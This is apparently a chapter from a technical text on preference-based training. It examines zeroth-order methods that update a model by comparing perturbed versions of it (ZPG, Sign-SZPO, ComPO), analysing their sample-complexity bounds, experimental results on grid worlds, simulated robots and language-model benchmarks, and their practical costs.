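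Automated judges often work better with pairs too. In Yu's tests, language models were 7 to 10 points more accurate when they compared two outcomes than when they scored each separately, and the stronger judge had the larger gap. Image generation also relies on comparisons. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examined ten technical reports on leading image systems from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that the systems had converged on combining DPO and GRPO in their final training stage.

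## Updating a model by comparing perturbed versions of it

The methods in the previous section treat a comparison as a label on two responses, and a computer works out from the label how to change the parameters. A developer can also compare parameter settings directly by altering the model slightly, finding out whether the altered version is better, and moving the parameters accordingly. The parameters are like the bass and treble settings in the hearing aid example, except that there may be billions of them.

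### Asking people about a perturbed policy

Zhang and Ying do this with a method called zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG). It suits policies that act in several steps, such as a robot controller. Each attempt at the task has a total reward between 0 and B, which affects the judges' answers but which the learner never sees. The aim is to raise V(θ), the mean reward of a policy with d parameters θ. One update has five steps:

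1. Draw a random unit vector v and form a second policy with parameters θ + hv.
2. Run both policies N times, and pair each attempt by one with an attempt by the other.
3. Show every pair to M judges, and record the share p who prefer the second policy's attempt.
4. Turn each share into a difference in reward by inverting the link function. For Bradley–Terry judges with γ = 1/4 the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a share of 60 percent becomes 0.41. The average over the N pairs, D, estimates V(θ + hv) − V(θ).
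5. Move θ a short way along (d/h)·D·v.

Here D/h estimates the slope along v, and the factor d restores the gradient's full length, as it did for the comparison gradient.

Because ZPG inverts the link for each pair before averaging, it can in principle account for rare disasters, which a win rate hides, but only with a very large panel. A share of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite inverse, so ZPG moves extreme shares to a cut-off. With 1,000 judges and a cut-off of 0.001, as in Zhang and Ying's experiments, the largest loss it can estimate is ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.9. In the earlier example, a risky action earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, while a safe action earns 0. ZPG would estimate the difference as 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.21, when it is actually −1.1, and would therefore learn to take the risk.

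### What the bound implies for a large model

Zhang and Ying assume that V is smooth and that the learner knows the link. They prove that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the T updates, is at most of order

Bd/T + d²·√(log M)/√M + B·d^(3/2)/√N.

The first term would remain even if the learner knew every difference in mean reward exactly, because each update tests a single direction, and a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared gradient. The second term comes from estimating each share p with M judges, and the third from the randomness of the N attempts. ZPG divides both kinds of error by h, so the bound uses a moderate h that balances them against curvature, as in the section on noise.

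To bring the gradient's length down to β, each term must be at most about β². That takes of order Bd/β² updates, d⁴/β⁴ judges per pair and B²d³/β⁴ pairs per update. Multiplied together, and apart from a logarithm, these come to

B³d⁸/β¹⁰

answers. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the total by 256. For a model with a billion parameters, d⁸ is 10⁷², and even the number of updates is of order a billion. The constants are no comfort either. The proof treats the steepness of the inverse link as fixed, but for Bradley–Terry judges it grows as exp(B) and reaches about 485 million at B = 20.

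This is only an upper bound, and much of the eighth power probably comes from the way ZPG uses its answers. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong's method for smooth judges needs on the order of d²/β⁶ comparisons, although its judges compare the options themselves instead of random attempts. In practice, ZPG also worked with far fewer answers than its bound. Zhang and Ying tested it on a policy with 100 parameters, for which d⁸ is 10¹⁶. They used 1,000 updates, 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, which still adds up to a billion answers.

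The task was to collect rewards on a grid of 25 squares, where each move went the opposite way with probability 0.4. The table shows the mean reward of the final policies. The block version of ZPG perturbs only some of the parameters at a time and has the same theoretical bound. Weibull judges follow an asymmetric link function. Both versions of ZPG were given this function, while the other methods assumed Bradley–Terry judges throughout.

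| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG, block version | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

ZPG did better than PPO and DPO, but the evidence is weak. Each figure has a margin of about 0.09, which covers variation between evaluations of the final policy but not between training runs. The block version improved by 0.26 with only a tenth as many judges, so random variation between training runs may well exceed the gap of 0.14 between ZPG and PPO in the first column. PPO's reward model also received only half as many answers as ZPG. DPO's poor result is largely due to a penalty that kept it close to a bad reference policy.

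### Using only the sign

ZPG requires a known link function. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes this requirement by keeping only the sign of the difference. In each of N comparisons, a judge chooses between a batch of D attempts by the perturbed policy and a batch by the current one. The parameters then move a fixed distance along v if the perturbed policy wins the majority of comparisons, and along −v otherwise. This resembles the ascent method of Saha and colleagues, but uses a majority vote instead of a single comparison.

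With the best choice of h, the average length of the gradient is at most of order

√d · ( √(B/T) + 1/(√γ·N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ),

up to logarithmic factors. The first two terms call for about d³/β⁶ answers in all, if B and γ are fixed. This is far below d⁸/β¹⁰, but for a billion parameters it is still 10²⁷.

More answers do not reduce the last term. Here ε_D is roughly the gap in mean reward below which the majority may prefer the worse policy. Zhang and Ying illustrate it by comparing two policies. The first always earns 1. The second earns 2 with probability q, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The second policy's mean reward is 1 + q, so it is better for every positive q. But a judge who sees one attempt from each policy and always picks the higher reward prefers the second with probability 0.2 + 0.8q, which is less than half until q exceeds 0.375.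 For a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1/4, the threshold is 0.277. When q is positive but below the judge's threshold, adding votes makes the majority more likely to choose the worse policy.

Larger batches help because their average reward is closer to the policy's mean. According to Zhang and Ying, ε_D is at most of order B/√D. Making the last term small then takes on the order of B²d²/β⁴ attempts per batch, or 10,000 for d = 100 and B = β = 1, ignoring constants. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

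The experiments compared single attempts, so D was 1. Two simulated robots each had a policy with about 6,000 parameters, initially trained to imitate an expert. Every method got 1,000 updates, and 101 simulated judges compared each pair. The judges followed either the logistic link function of the Bradley–Terry model or a linear one, and all methods that needed a link function assumed the logistic one.

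| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

These are averages over 50 runs, so they are much more reliable than the grid results. With the wrong link, ZPG lost about 390 points on HalfCheetah and 250 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying point out that the wrong link still gives ZPG the right sign, so the error mainly distorts its step lengths. The robots' movements were mostly deterministic, which makes a misleading majority unlikely. PPO did so badly because its reward model was trained on about half of an already small sample, and the policy learned to exploit the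 model's mistakes.

### Testing perturbations with stored preferences

If a computer can do the comparing, it becomes practical to test thousands of perturbations. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to counter likelihood displacement in language models, which occurs when training raises the probability of a preferred response relative to the rejected one but lowers it in absolute terms. The previous section showed how DPO can cause this when g_w and g_l, the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, point in similar directions. The damage can be serious in mathematics, because few responses are correct and most of the lost probability goes to wrong ones.

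Noam Razin and colleagues found that discarding pairs with similar internal representations reduces displacement. Chen and colleagues, who extended ComPO in September 2026, prefer to use such pairs in a different way. They set aside every pair whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3, which means that neither response is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. They call these pairs noisy, although the labels may be correct. They first run DPO on the remaining pairs, then perturb the resulting model at random and apply a one-bit test to each perturbation:

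- it is favourable if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely;
- otherwise it is unfavourable.

A program calculates the probabilities that each perturbed model assigns to two stored responses, so no person judges the models or reads anything they write. The only outside judgement is the label that marks one response as preferred. The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences, so even this label came from an AI.

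ComPO adds up the favourable perturbations and subtracts the unfavourable ones. For a single pair and very short perturbations, one can work out where this sum points. Let φ be the angle between g_w and g_l. A favourable perturbation lies within 90 degrees of g_w and more than 90 degrees from g_l, which is true of a share φ/360° of all directions. These directions lie symmetrically around

g_w/‖g_w‖ − g_l/‖g_l‖,

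so on average the sum points that way. DPO follows g_w − g_l, without scaling the gradients to equal length. In the earlier example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), a DPO step of size a lowered the preferred response's log-probability by a. The scaled difference is (0.11, −0.45). A step along it raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.11a and lowers the rejected one's by 0.24a. With enough perturbations, the test therefore does avoid displacement on the pair it uses. But a computer can calculate the same vector exactly from two ordinary gradients.

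### From the theorem to a usable method

The convergence theorem for ComPO assumes that a hidden smooth objective agrees with every test result and that its gradient is approximately sparse, with s measuring how many entries matter. The basic method recovers the direction by one-bit compressed sensing, as Cai and colleagues do. It reaches a point where the gradient is shorter than β after about s·log(2d/s)/β² tests, apart from a smaller logarithmic term. The number of parameters, d, appears inside a logarithm, so billions of parameters would add little to the number of tests.

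However, the first assumption cannot hold exactly. Wherever a smooth objective has a non-zero gradient, half of all very short perturbations improve it. The test accepts a share φ/360° of them, which is less than half unless g_w and g_l point in exactly opposite directions.

The practical version simplifies the method in three ways:

- It perturbs only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. In Mistral-7B this layer has about 130 million weights.
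- Instead of solving the compressed-sensing problem, it sets small entries of the estimated direction to zero. For Mistral-7B it keeps about 1.2 percent of them, or 1.5 million weights.
- It skips the update if at most 20 percent of the perturbations are favourable. Otherwise the step length is proportional to the favourable share.

By the formula above, the 20 percent rule skips a pair when the angle between its gradients is 72 degrees or less. DPO is most likely to cause displacement on these similar pairs. Chen and colleagues counted favourable perturbations for ten noisy pairs and found averages between 242 and 591. At 1,600 perturbations per pair, the usual number for Mistral-7B, the rule would skip three of the ten.

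The estimated directions are also very inaccurate. Even with an exact sign test, 1,600 random perturbations in 130 million dimensions give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.003. Removing the estimate's small entries improves it substantially only if very few weights matter. By the calculation for sparse gradients in the section on random probes, 1,600 answers are enough to identify about 27 important weights, whereas ComPO changes 1.5 million.

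Direct measurements are more encouraging. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an update made the preferred response 3 percent more likely and the rejected one 10 percent less likely. Neither probability moved in the wrong direction in any reported trial with Llama and Gemma models. The 2025 paper calls the Mistral-7B results mixed and suggests that the model's limited capacity may be the reason. These measurements cover only the training pairs, so they don't show how the probabilities of other responses changed.

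### Benchmark results and costs

ComPO used only 100 noisy pairs in the main experiments. The table shows win rates in percent on two benchmarks where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. Only AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. In the DPO rows, "before" means DPO on all pairs, and "after" means DPO on the clean pairs followed by ComPO.

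| Model | Starting method | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | DPO | 9.7 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | DPO | 24.1 | 26.2 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | DPO | 4.1 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | DPO | 32.6 | 35.8 | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | SimPO | 40.2 | 42.3 | 20.8 | 22.0 |
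| Llama-3-8B Instruct | SimPO | 48.7 | 49.5 | 36.3 | 37.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | SimPO | 60.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

ComPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 are consistent but smaller than the reported scores suggest. The 2025 paper states that the ComPO results in the DPO rows are the best of five runs. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the five runs averaged 25.0, which reduces the gain over DPO from 2.0 points to 0.9, about one standard deviation between runs. Simply leaving out the noisy pairs gave a score of 23.9, about the same as DPO.

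Chen and colleagues suggest that the same model's Arena-Hard score fell because its answers were shorter, averaging 468 in length instead of 513. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 3,300 perturbations per pair, ComPO raised the Arena-Hard score slightly, from 10.4 to 11.4.

The average AlpacaEval 2 score for Mistral-7B Instruct rose from 24.7 with 800 perturbations to 26.5 with 5,400. Using 300 noisy pairs instead of 100, or perturbing three layers instead of one, added a point or less. The threshold for small entries, which determines how many weights ComPO updates, mattered more. Without the length adjustment, the model won 16.2 percent of comparisons before ComPO. Afterward it won 15.7 percent when ComPO updated every weight in the output layer, 19.2 percent when it updated 1 percent of them, and 16.1 percent when it updated 0.15 percent. This sensitivity is hard to explain if the estimate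 is mostly noise. A comparison with random updates of the same size and sparsity would show how much of the gain depends on the estimated direction.

For Mistral-7B, 600 perturbations took 50 seconds on 30 graphics processors. At that speed, 1,600 perturbations for each of 100 pairs take 3.7 hours, or about 110 processor-hours. Computing ordinary gradients for the same 100 pairs would take a tiny fraction of this time. ComPO's advantage is supposed to be memory. It needed about 23 gigabytes per processor for Llama-3-8B, while DPO needed 77 on different hardware. But most of this saving should come from updating only the output layer, and an ordinary gradient for that layer would also avoid backpropagation through the rest of the model.

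### The online version

In the 2026 version, the model also writes new responses during training. These responses are unlabeled and do not affect the estimated direction. ComPO uses them to measure how far the model has drifted from the reference model, by averaging the difference in log-probability per token. When the drift exceeds a threshold, ComPO takes shorter steps. It can also return to earlier batches that passed the 20 percent rule and test them with new perturbations.

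The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | DPO | Offline ComPO | With drift control | With repeated batches too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Base | 15.28 | 16.20 | 17.43 | 18.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 11.72 | 12.35 | 12.70 | 13.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B Instruct | 38.30 | 40.00 | 42.07 | 42.55 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in the same order. Gemma's rose the most, from 57.7 with offline ComPO to 63.7 with both additions. The differences for Llama are smaller than the typical spread between runs in the earlier Mistral tests.

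Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of ComPO, which calculates the KL divergence of each proposed model exactly and rejects any model beyond a fixed limit. A model within the limit is close to the best such model if its implicit rewards are accurate and the reference model gives enough probability to every response that matters. The theorem doesn't show that ComPO's updates make the implicit rewards accurate. It also doesn't cover the version in the experiments, which measures the drift of the current model instead of the proposed one and only shortens the steps rather than rejecting models.

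### When perturbing parameters is worth the cost

Perturbing the parameters discards information that a developer usually has. Both ZPG and Sign-SZPO ran on policies for which a computer can calculate ∇log π, the gradient of the log-probability of a whole attempt, by adding up the gradients for its actions. Random events in the environment don't prevent this, because the parameters affect only the actions. If both attempts in a pair come from the current policy and r̂ is the difference in reward that ZPG obtains by inverting the link, then

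∇V ≈ ½ · average of r̂·(∇log π(first attempt) − ∇log π(second attempt)).

This estimate doesn't need a perturbed policy, a reward model or the DPO formula. As with the win-rate gradient in the previous section, the number of answers it uses need not grow with the number of parameters. The estimate would have been a more demanding baseline than PPO or DPO.

The case for perturbation is stronger when nobody can calculate ∇log π. This can happen when a developer is tuning a commercial model through a few exposed settings, or a system that combines fixed rules with several programs. With only ten such settings, even d³ scaling may be acceptable, and the judges can compare the system's actual behaviour.

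Saving memory can be another reason to update a model by perturbing it. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models this way, which avoids the memory that backpropagation requires. But they could calculate the training loss for each perturbed model, so every perturbation returned a number instead of a single bit. ComPO could use a number too, because its program already calculates how much each log-probability changes before it reduces the result to favourable or unfavourable.
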